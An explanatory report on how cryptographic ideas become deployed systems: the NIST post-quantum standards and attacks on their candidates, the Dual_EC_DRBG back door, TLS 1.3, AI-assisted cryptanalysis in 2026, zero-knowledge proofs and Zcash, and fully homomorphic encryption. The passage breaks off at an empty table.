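NIST started without a settled plan. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) says the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. In 2015, it told those who had not yet moved to save their money for quantum-resistant algorithms. There were no standards for these algorithms at the time, and nobody had examined the candidates carefully enough to write one.

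NIST received 82 submissions by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. In July 2022 it picked four winners. They included Kyber, which sets up shared keys and became ML-KEM, and Dilithium, which makes signatures and became ML-DSA. Both use structured lattices. A third winner, SPHINCS+, makes signatures from hash functions and so doesn't depend on lattices.

A standard based on learning with errors must fix q and the size of the errors, which a paper can leave open. Smaller errors make the secret easier to find, while larger ones make decryption more likely to fail. ML-KEM fixes q at 3,329 and offers three sizes. At the middle size, the errors lie between −2 and 2, and decryption fails less than once in 2¹⁶⁰ attempts. The public key is 1,184 bytes long, compared with 32 bytes for an elliptic-curve key that does the same job. NIST defined its security levels by comparison with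 familiar ciphers, so the middle size should be at least as hard to break as a cipher with a 192-bit key.

Each team also had to supply working code and test data (inputs with their correct outputs). A faulty program may decrypt its own messages and still be incompatible with other programs. Companies that sell cryptography to the US government have to pass tests of this kind.

A standard gives implementers an agreed format, so that their systems can communicate. Chrome turned on Kyber by default in April 2024, four months before NIST published the standard. NIST changed some details in the standardized version, ML-KEM, which made it incompatible with the older Kyber, and Chrome had to switch in November. NIST also negotiated licenses for patents that might have covered Kyber, which could not have been done by publishing a paper.

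### Attacks on the candidates

Most of the eight years went into letting people attack the candidates. By 2023 they had broken about half of the 69, including more than a third of those NIST had advanced to the second round, according to Daniel Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*. The paper counts a scheme as broken if its smallest version falls short of the minimum security level.

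Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, from 2005, was one of three finalist signature schemes when, in February 2022, Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key at the lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a key-exchange scheme that used maps between elliptic curves, came from a 2011 design. On July 5, 2022, NIST kept it in the competition for further study. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem from 1997, 14 years older than SIKE's design.

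Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019. They combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve key exchange, so an attacker would have had to break both. Most current web deployments of ML-KEM use the same precaution.

In July 2026 an AI model found a serious attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme in a later NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved the scheme's key strength in bits, which cuts an attacker's work to roughly its square root. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the model found the attack, which took 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

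An attack can take effect within days because anyone can run it and see whether it works. A new scheme needs years of scrutiny because its designers claim that no such attack exists, and nobody can check that directly. Long survival is weak evidence of security if few people tried to break the scheme. Rainbow lasted 17 years before it was broken, and learning with errors has lasted 21 so far, but far more people have worked on learning with errors.

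Theoretical attacks are harder to judge. In April 2024, four months before the standards came out, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that appeared to solve a version of learning with errors in reasonable time. Other researchers found a fatal mistake in it eight days later.

If NIST had finished three years earlier, Rainbow might have become a standard. The companies in 3GPP, by contrast, settled on codes for 5G after only months of argument, because radio noise, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to a code's weaknesses, and simulation can show how well the code corrects errors.

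### A standard with a suspected back door

Dual_EC_DRBG was the random-number standard that came under suspicion after the Snowden disclosures. NIST published it in 2006 as one of four approved ways to generate the random numbers used to make keys.

The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it calculates sQ, which supplies the output, and sP, which supplies the next secret number. Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

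d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP,

so that person can calculate the next secret number from the output and predict everything that follows. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

The NSA supplied the points, and nobody explained how it chose them. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the possible back door in August 2007, 14 months after publication, but NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 NIST advised against using it, and that December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in a widely used product. NIST formally removed it in 2015. No one has shown publicly that the NSA knows d. But in 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that someone had replaced the point Q.

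Dual_EC_DRBG had official approval, test data and fixed parameters, but the parameters made it dangerous. Public criticism of it was sound, yet NIST did nothing about it for six years. An outside review in 2014 recommended that the agency hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA. NIST's competition for quantum-resistant algorithms was much more open, with submissions from around the world and public comments on each round.

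### Proofs before release in TLS 1.3

For earlier versions of TLS, engineers published a standard, researchers found attacks, and the engineers patched it. The IETF tried to reverse the order with TLS 1.3. It invited researchers to analyze the drafts, and a workshop in February 2016 focused on whether the protocol was ready.

Cas Cremers and colleagues modeled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exists within its model. When they added a proposed feature that lets a user log in after the connection has started, Tamarin found an attack that let someone impersonate the user. The designers fixed the problem before anyone depended on the feature. Other groups wrote proofs by hand or verified working code.

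The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, after four years and 28 drafts. It took so long partly because of the proofs and partly because some connections failed in trials when network equipment rejected messages it didn't recognize. The designers fixed this by making TLS 1.3 connections look like resumed sessions of the previous version.

In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack that the proofs did not cover. If two machines share a key set up in advance, an attacker can in some cases send one machine's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself instead of the other machine. The proofs assumed that each such key belonged to one client and one server, but a real machine can act as both. The attack affects an unusual configuration and not ordinary web browsing, which is a much better record than earlier versions had.

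### Who has the new protection

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says that ML-KEM is in most web servers and browsers, Signal, iMessage, and SSH, which administrators use to control remote computers. In March 2024, Cloudflare reported that nearly 2 percent of its TLS 1.3 connections used quantum-resistant key exchange. By October 2025, more than half of the human (non-bot) traffic to its network used it. These figures cover only one company's traffic, and many back-end connections are harder to observe.

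Post-quantum signatures have been deployed more slowly than post-quantum key exchange. As Ryan explains, key exchange is more urgent because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, whereas forging a signature to impersonate a website requires having the quantum computer at the time of the connection. The new signatures are also much larger. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature, and opening a web page usually involves several signatures.

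The same reasoning about recorded messages appears in the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 22. The government's most important civilian systems must use quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. FedScoop gives 2035 as the date for full migration. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to prioritize systems holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030.

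National security systems follow separate rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Such orders reach well beyond the government, because suppliers rarely want to maintain two versions of a product. But some companies had already set themselves earlier dates. In March 2026, before the executive order, Google set a date of 2029, according to *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

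### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published lattice results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Two weeks earlier, the company had shown them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers. The most important result is a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, including versions of learning with errors.

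CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial. The work grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each structured block in the table A. Cryptographers had expected exponential growth. If the multiple is set to 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 increases n^(log₂ n) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while 2ⁿ increases from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

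Breaking ML-KEM this way would take far more than the 2⁶⁴ operations in this comparison, because the multiple in the exponent is large and depends on the number of blocks. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, many more than older attacks need. Both standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so they avoid the increases in n that favor the new algorithm.

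The panel expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter at practical sizes. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer operations. It also wants NIST to standardize more systems that rest on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for systems based on unstructured lattices. One of these, FrodoKEM, lost in NIST's competition, and its public keys are about 13 times as long as ML-KEM's at the same security level.

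NIST (2026) said in a statement on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic itself said the findings have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

### The undisclosed findings

A separate set of findings is still secret. On December 2 the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms, and eight large technology companies supported the call.

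Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which algorithms are affected, how much work an attack takes or whether it needs a quantum computer.

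Outsiders have tried to work this out from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to remove several unapproved methods but allows RSA with at least 3,072 bits as a stopgap. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier has heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, is broken in the cryptographers' sense, which need not mean that anyone can read the traffic. According to SMBlog, the advice on RSA implies that AI has made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The guidance is weak evidence either way because, as Matishak and Martin note, none of the methods on its removal list was approved for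 those systems.

In response to the findings, Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organizations may find this harder, and Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down. But they have finished standards to move to, which did not exist in 2015.

The new schemes have been tested for less time than the old ones, which is why Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice to adopt them quickly. AI could partly compensate for the shorter testing period if the companies also reported their failed attacks. CIRG has asked them to report which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

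### The milestones

| Milestone | Lattice-based key exchange | Lattice-based signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | 1982 for secure encryption | 1980s |
| Proof of possibility | 1997, and 2005 for learning with errors, given a hardness assumption | 2008, given a hardness assumption |
| Practical construction | 2017 (Kyber) | 2017 (Dilithium) |
| First real system | 2022 (OpenSSH, with a different lattice scheme), 2023 (Signal, with Kyber) | By 2026, for some software and certificates |
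| Standard | August 2024 | August 2024 |
| Default use | October 2025 for people's traffic to Cloudflare | Not reached |

Quantum-resistant key exchange covered most of that traffic 20 years after Regev's paper and 14 months after the standard. HTTPS took 17 years after the TLS standard to reach most desktop page loads. The switch to quantum-resistant key exchange was much easier because a few browser makers and network companies could make it through software updates, without millions of website owners having to do anything.

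## How did zero-knowledge proofs go from a 1985 definition to cryptocurrency systems?

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A customer could use one to show that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth, or that she owns the money she is spending without saying which coins are hers. Cryptographers defined these proofs in 1985, and a year later they could construct one for any statement whose solution is easy to check. Zcash, the cryptocurrency that first put such general proofs into wide use, started in October 2016.

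### The definition

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989; first version 1985) describes interactive proofs, in which the reader can toss coins and, unlike the reader of an ordinary proof, ask questions. This reader, called the verifier, has limited time and exchanges messages with a prover who has unlimited computing power. An interactive proof must have completeness, meaning that an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier of a true statement, and soundness, meaning that no prover, however powerful or dishonest, has more than a tiny chance of convincing her of a false one.

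A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. The definition requires a simulator, a program that never talks to the prover yet produces conversations that nobody can efficiently tell from real ones. The verifier could have run the simulator herself, so the real conversation gives her no other information. This must hold even if she cheats when choosing her questions.

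A protocol that Claus Schnorr of the University of Frankfurt designed for smart cards shows how this works. A slightly simplified version uses the prime 23 and the base 2. When the powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves remainder 1. Alice's secret is 7, and her public value is 13, the remainder of 2⁷. She wants to show Bob that she knows the secret.

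1. Alice picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. This is her commitment.
2. Bob sends a random challenge, 3.
3. Alice calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends its remainder on division by 11, which is 4.
4. Bob checks that 2⁴ = 16 matches 9 × 13³. Since 13³ leaves 12, and 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16, he accepts.

Anyone who can answer two different challenges after sending the same commitment can calculate the secret, so an impostor, who doesn't know it, can prepare for only one. For example, if the answers were 4 for the challenge 3 and 7 for the challenge 5, the answers would differ by 3 and the challenges by 2. Twice the secret would then have to leave remainder 3 on division by 11, so the secret would be 7. An impostor's chance of success is 1 in 11 here and 1 in 2⁷² in Schnorr's design.

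A simulator can fake the conversation by working backwards. It picks the challenge 6 and the answer 8, then works out a commitment that fits. 2⁸ leaves remainder 3 and 13⁶ leaves remainder 6, so the commitment must be 12. The conversation 12, 6, 8 passes Bob's check, though it was made without the secret. A recording therefore proves nothing to anyone else. Bob is convinced only because Alice sent her commitment before she saw his challenge.

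This simulator relies on Bob picking his challenge at random. Schnorr (1990) pointed out in *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards* that a dishonest Bob could make the challenge depend on the commitment, so the protocol isn't fully zero-knowledge. He argued only informally that the protocol reveals nothing useful.

### From one secret to any statement

In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every statement with an efficiently checkable solution has a zero-knowledge proof, if secure encryption exists. They did this by translating any such statement into a puzzle about a network of dots and lines, in which each dot must be given one of three colors so that no line joins two dots of the same color.

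The prover shuffles the three colors, encrypts the color of every dot and sends the result. The verifier picks a line, and the prover reveals the colors at its two ends. The verifier sees only two different random colors. If the prover has no valid coloring, at least one line joins two dots of the same color. In a network with 1,000 lines, a cheater may survive a single round with probability 0.999, so the two repeat the process, reshuffling the colors each time. After 20,000 rounds, the cheater's chance of surviving them all is about two in a billion.

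That procedure takes a lot of work for one small puzzle. The same year, Fiat and Shamir wrote in *How To Prove Yourself* that the practical significance of these general proofs was "still unclear". Practical use still required a way to avoid the back-and-forth between prover and verifier, proofs short enough to send, and a prover that finished in reasonable time.

### Removing the conversation

Fiat and Shamir removed the need for a conversation by replacing the verifier with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length. In the example above, Alice calculates the challenge herself by hashing her commitment together with a message. She can't choose the challenge first, as the simulator does, because changing the commitment changes the hash. The result is a signature on the message that anyone can check later.

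The change lets a forger at home try one commitment after another until the hash produces a challenge she has prepared for, whereas an impostor at a border gets one attempt and may lose her card. Fiat and Shamir had considered a one-in-a-million chance of success low enough for passports and credit cards. If a blank card costs $1 and the guard confiscates it after each failure, each success costs the impostor about a million dollars. For signatures, they wanted a forger to need 2⁷² attempts. Their signatures took 265 or 521 bytes, depending on key size, and the shorter ones needed about 32 multiplications, compared with 768 for RSA.

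Schnorr's signatures were only 27 bytes long, but he applied for a patent on the scheme in 1989. The remote-login program OpenSSH adopted a variant in 2014, after the patent had expired. Like Schnorr's signatures, the lattice signature standard ML-DSA uses the Fiat–Shamir method.

The security proof assumes that the hash function is truly random, but no real hash function is, because anyone can read its code and calculate its output.

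### Making proofs short

Suppose the statement to be proved is that a program produces a certain output. The obvious proof is a record of every step, but checking it takes as long as running the program. In the early 1990s theorists found a way to rewrite the record as a probabilistically checkable proof, in which any mistake in the original affects much of the new version. Walfish and Blumberg explain in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that a verifier who reads just three randomly chosen bits of this proof has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

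The record is even longer than the original, so sending all of it would defeat the purpose. In 1992 Joe Kilian had the prover hash the record's entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, repeating this until a single hash remained. The prover sends this hash, which fixes every entry. When the verifier asks for an entry, the prover sends it with the hashes that connect it to the top. For a record with a billion entries, that means 30 hashes, or about 960 bytes. Silvio Micali then used the Fiat–Shamir method to remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. ZKProof (2020), a community that works on standards for these proofs, describes how to add zero knowledge with little overhead.

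By the mid-1990s, theorists therefore knew how to construct short proofs for general statements, but nobody could produce one in practice. Walfish and Blumberg say that generating and checking such a proof would have taken thousands of years and required more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe.

From about 2007, researchers looked for simpler ways to encode a computation. In 2013 Parno, Howell and colleagues, in *Pinocchio*, presented a system that handled ordinary programs written in a subset of the C language. Pinocchio first turns the program into multiplications. Suppose Alice wants to show that she knows a number whose fourth power is 81. The number is 3, and the multiplications are 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. She finds polynomials L, R and O that give the left input, right input and output of the first multiplication when x = 1, and those of the second when x = 2:

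L(x) = R(x) = 6x − 3, and O(x) = 72x − 63.

Because both multiplications are correct, L × R − O is zero at 1 and at 2, so (x − 1)(x − 2) divides it exactly:

(6x − 3)² − (72x − 63) = 36(x − 1)(x − 2).

A wrong multiplication would leave a remainder. The verifier only needs to check the equation at one secret point, so it doesn't need to see the polynomials. If the point is 5, both sides equal 432. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so with about 2²⁵⁰ points to choose from, a false equation almost never passes. A program with a million multiplications has much longer polynomials, but the verifier still checks them at a single point.

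The prover must not know that point, or she could invent numbers that satisfy the equation only there. Someone has to choose it, publish a disguised form that lets the prover calculate with it, and destroy the original.

A Pinocchio proof is 288 bytes long regardless of the program, and checking it typically takes 10 milliseconds. Producing one took 19 to 60 times less work than in earlier systems. Parno and colleagues estimated that the older general protocols would take hundreds to trillions of years, even on small problems. But Pinocchio has a weaker foundation, because the security proof depends on a family of hardness assumptions, some of which have turned out to be false.

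In 2016 Jens Groth reduced the proof to three points on an elliptic curve. In the workshop slides *Pinocchio*, Richter (2019) calls Groth's scheme the optimized version.

### Zcash

Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone can follow payments from one account to another. *Zcash Protocol Specification* (Hopwood, Bowe and colleagues, 2019) describes Zcash as an implementation of Zerocash, a 2014 academic design, with improvements to security and speed. In a private Zcash payment, the sender proves that she owns a coin on the ledger, that the amounts balance, and that a serial number she publishes belongs to the coin. The network rejects repeated serial numbers, so she can't spend the coin twice. The payment doesn't reveal to the network which coin she spent, how much it was worth or who received it.

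Before the launch in October 2016, six people each generated one part of the secret point. Sophos (2019) reports that they removed the wireless chips from new computers, wrote the public results to DVDs and destroyed the machines. If at least one of the six was honest, nobody could have reconstructed the secret.

At first, a private Zcash payment required a 296-byte proof that took about 40 seconds and more than 3 gigabytes of memory to produce, which ruled out phones. In October 2018 Zcash switched to Groth's scheme. The proof shrank to 192 bytes, and producing it took a few seconds and about 40 megabytes of memory.

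### Compressing a blockchain

Thousands of computers check every transaction on Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, by carrying it out again. A rollup reduces this work by processing a large batch of transactions elsewhere and giving Ethereum a single proof that the results are correct. The first such systems opened around 2020. Although people call them zero-knowledge rollups, most don't hide the transactions. Their proofs are useful because they are short and quick to check.

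Rival "optimistic" rollups publish results without a proof and allow time for objections. BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification Economical* (2026) reports that the leading proof-based rollups hold about $3.3 billion, compared with over $40 billion in optimistic ones, and attributes the gap to the cost of proving. Cost is probably only part of the reason, because optimistic rollups could also run existing Ethereum programs earlier, which gave them time to attract users.

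Ethereum's developers now want proofs for the main network too, so that its computers can stop repeating each transaction. A new block appears every 12 seconds, so a prover must finish each proof within that time. Succinct, a company that makes proving software, managed this in May 2025. According to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, the proof was 1 megabyte, thousands of times larger than one of Groth's. *Scaling the L1 to Gigagas with Real-Time Proving* reports that Succinct used a cluster of about 160 graphics cards, and that even a cheap hobby computer can check such a proof in milliseconds.

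The hardware needed for real-time proving has since fallen quickly, as shown by FXStreet's *Pico Prism proves 99.6% of ETH blocks in real time* (2025), Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* and Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (2026).

| Date | Graphics cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 160 | One block of 143 transactions in 10.8 seconds (The Block) |
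| September 2025 | 64 | 99.6% of blocks in real time (FXStreet) |
| Late 2025 | 16 | 99.7% of blocks in under 12 seconds (Succinct) |
| July 2026 | 4 | 99% of blocks within 9.7 seconds (Sun) |

In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set targets of $100,000 for hardware and 10 kilowatts for power, so that people could run a prover at home. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum hitting real-time zk-proof milestone is ‘ZK man on the moon moment’*, the May 2025 cluster had drawn nearly 100 kilowatts, which works out to about 0.3 kilowatt-hours per block. Four of the cards used in 2026 draw about 2.3 kilowatts at full power, or 0.006 kilowatt-hours per block, which costs a fraction of a cent.

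The overhead is still large. Succinct's first block took about 600 million processor steps, which one ordinary processor core can run in about 0.2 seconds. Proving it took four graphics cards 9.7 seconds. That is 39 card-seconds, almost 200 times as long, and each card does far more arithmetic per second than a core. Proving the block therefore took at least thousands of times as much computation as running it. This can be worthwhile when one proof saves thousands of computers from repeating the work.

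### Why did cryptocurrency come first?

Researchers had uses other than cryptocurrency in mind. Fiat and Shamir were thinking of identity cards, and the builders of the 2013 systems wanted to check work done by rented computers. Walfish and Blumberg wrote in 2015 that none of these systems was practical enough for its inventors to raise venture capital. Someone who rents a computer has a contract and can run part of the job again to check it, so they have little reason to use a proof that takes thousands of times more computation than the job itself.

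Cryptocurrencies had more to gain from zero-knowledge proofs because their ledgers are public, which creates a need for privacy, and because everyone has to check the same data without trusting whoever supplied it. They could also pay for the research. Zcash gave part of its newly created coins to its founders, and Fortune (2019) reports that this helped to fund the company behind it. The designers of a new currency also had no existing standard to follow, so they could choose any proof system, and people who distrusted it didn't have to buy the coins. A bank or passport office would first have needed agreement from many other organizations.

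In 2025, 39 years after Fiat and Shamir suggested using zero-knowledge proofs for ID cards, Google added them to Google Wallet for age checks. A phone can use them to prove that a government-signed ID shows its owner is over 18 without sending the owner's name or birth date. Earlier designs usually required governments to adopt special signatures. Google's design works with the elliptic-curve signatures that issuers already use, and the phone takes about a second to produce a proof.

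### Flaws in deployed systems

Because Zcash was first, it also relied on proof systems that few people had tried to break. On March 1, 2018, the Zcash cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found a way to create unlimited counterfeit coins (The Hacker News, 2019). Zcash had used a variant of Pinocchio whose key generation published some unnecessary numbers. A cheating prover could use them to get around a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another (OSV, *CVE-2019-7167*, 2019). The six people's precautions could not prevent this, because the mistake was in the procedure they followed.

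Only four people at Zcash knew about the flaw, according to CyberScoop. The switch to Groth's scheme that October removed it, and the company kept it secret until February 2019 so that projects that had copied the code could fix their own versions.

A second counterfeiting flaw lasted four years. In May 2022 Zcash opened a new private pool, Orchard, with a proof system that needed no secret setup. On May 29, 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby found that the rules for its proofs lacked a constraint, so a prover could feed false inputs into an elliptic-curve calculation. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that Hornby had help from Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model released the day before. Developers had fixed the flaw by June 2. Orchard then held roughly 4.5 million coins, or about 27 percent of the supply (Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC)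 Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* (2026)).

Wilcox and colleagues think nobody had exploited the flaw, but they can't prove it, because Zcash's privacy would also hide counterfeit coins. In July Zcash opened a new pool, Ironwood, to replace Orchard. The amounts that leave Orchard are public, so the network can block withdrawals that exceed the total deposited. This protects the total supply, but if someone had made counterfeits and withdrew them first, some honest users would be unable to withdraw their own coins.

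Zcash (2026) says Ironwood runs on a formally verified version of the Orchard rules, which means a computer has checked a proof that the rules are correct. *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (The Block, 2026) quotes developers as saying that AI had cut this kind of work from years to weeks. Rollup software has had similar bugs. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe one that their AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, the system behind the four-card result. It would have let a cheater forge a check on elliptic curves in any program that used the library.

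Researchers have also attacked the Fiat–Shamir method itself. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that become insecure when a real hash function replaces the verifier, but they had designed those protocols to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a standard proof system used in practice. In their attack, the program being proved computes the hash function itself, so it can predict the challenge, which lets the prover fit a false result to it. The attack can be adapted to any hash function, and any program can be rewritten to make it vulnerable without changing its outputs.

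Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls these situations highly contrived, but says the result rules out a general security proof for the method. Both descriptions are fair, because the attack works on a standard proof system but requires unusual programs. An attacker would have to get people to accept a program she had written, which is a real concern for services that prove programs submitted by strangers. Fenzi's *How to prove more false statements* (2026) has since extended the limitations to another common way of encoding computations.

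### The milestones

| Milestone | Fiat–Shamir signatures | Short zero-knowledge proofs for general statements |
|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | 1980s | 1985 for zero knowledge |
| Proof of possibility | 1986, assuming a truly random hash function | 1986 for general proofs, 1992 for short ones, given a hardness assumption |
| Practical construction | 1986 | 2013 (Pinocchio) |
| First real system | By 2014 (OpenSSH) | 2016 (Zcash) |
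| Standard | 2017 (IETF, for the variant in OpenSSH) | No general standard |
| Default use | 2023 for new OpenSSH keys | Not reached |

Zcash launched 31 years after the definition of zero knowledge, and 28 of those years passed before Pinocchio provided a practical construction. For web encryption, by contrast, most of the lag came after a practical construction existed.

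## Why is fully homomorphic encryption still costly so long after it was shown to be possible?

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could send encrypted records to a cloud company, which could run any program on them and return an encrypted answer that only the hospital can read. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos posed the problem in 1978, and Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, solved it in 2009. In 2026 a program still often takes thousands of times longer to run on encrypted data than on plain data.

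RSA lets people multiply numbers while they are encrypted. In the earlier example with n = 55 and the public exponent 3, the message 2 is encrypted as 8 and the message 3 as 27. Multiplying 8 by 27 gives 216, which leaves remainder 51 on division by 55, and 51 is the encryption of 6. Goldwasser and Micali's system lets people add encrypted bits. A general program needs both addition and multiplication, and for 31 years nobody could do an unlimited number of both on encrypted data.

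### How noise spoils the calculation

The easiest scheme to follow uses whole numbers. Gentry published it in 2010 with Marten van Dijk, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. The secret key is an odd number p, and a bit m becomes

c = m + 2r + pq,

where r is a small random number and q is a large one. Take p = 101. To decrypt, the owner finds the remainder of c on division by 101, choosing the one between −50 and 50. An even remainder means 0 and an odd one means 1. This remainder is m + 2r, the noise. Here are three encryptions of 1:

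| r | Noise | q | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 411 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 308 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 205 |

The first two numbers multiply to 126,588, which has noise 7 × 5 = 35. That is odd, so the owner correctly reads 1. Multiplying by the third number raises the noise to 105, which is more than half of 101. The owner sees 105 − 101 = 4, which is even, and reads 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.

Addition increases the noise much less than multiplication does, because the noise in the two numbers is only added together. A bigger key leaves room for more multiplications, but the noise soon outgrows it. Squaring a number ten times in succession, starting from noise of 7, produces noise of 7¹⁰²⁴, which has 866 digits, and the key would have to be longer still.

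### Bootstrapping

Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, starts from the fact that decryption is itself a program, so a server can run it on encrypted data. The owner gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. When an encrypted bit becomes too noisy, the server uses this copy to run the decryption program on it. Decryption removes the old noise, but because the key was encrypted, the result is also encrypted, and its noise comes only from the steps of the decryption program.

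Suppose the decryption program always leaves noise below 1,000, and p is about 10 million. Multiplying two refreshed bits gives noise below 1 million, which is less than half of p. The server then refreshes the result, which brings the noise back below 1,000, and can repeat these steps indefinitely.

This works only if decryption is simple enough to finish before the noise it adds gets too large. In Gentry's first scheme, decryption wasn't simple enough, so he published a hint about the key that shortened the calculation. He also had to assume that neither the hint nor a key encrypted under itself reveals anything secret.

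Bootstrapping takes most of the computation because the server may have to run a whole decryption program after only a few useful steps. Decryption also involves taking a remainder, which is hard to do using only addition and multiplication. In CKKS, a popular scheme that calculates with approximate decimal numbers, most implementations replace the remainder with a long polynomial that approximates a sine wave. Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* that evaluating long polynomials is the bottleneck in their version of bootstrapping.

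### From 30 minutes to 5 milliseconds

Gentry and Halevi (2010) presented the first complete implementation in *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*. One bootstrapping operation took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the key size.

Researchers then tried to bootstrap less often. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping*, by Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan (2011), presented a "leveled" scheme based on learning with errors, the lattice problem behind the new NIST standards. After each multiplication, the server scales down the encrypted number and its noise together. Each successive multiplication then uses up a fixed number of digits instead of doubling the number needed. The owner has to decide in advance how many successive multiplications the program will need, but a short program needs no bootstrapping.

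Others reduced the computing time of bootstrapping itself, in two ways. Some schemes pack thousands of values into one encrypted object and refresh them together, which took about six minutes per batch in 2014, according to *FHEW* (Ducas and Micciancio, 2014). Ducas and Micciancio instead refreshed one bit at a time, in half a second. *Faster fully homomorphic encryption* (Chillotti, Gama and colleagues, 2017) cut the time per bit to less than a tenth of a second with a similar scheme, TFHE.

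For years, users had to choose between processing one value quickly and processing thousands with little computation per value. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) reduces this tradeoff with a version of CKKS bootstrapping that avoids the long polynomial. The method places each number on a circle whose circumference is the divisor. Adding the divisor goes once around the circle and returns to the same point, so finding the remainder takes no extra work.

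| Who and when | Hardware | Values refreshed together | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
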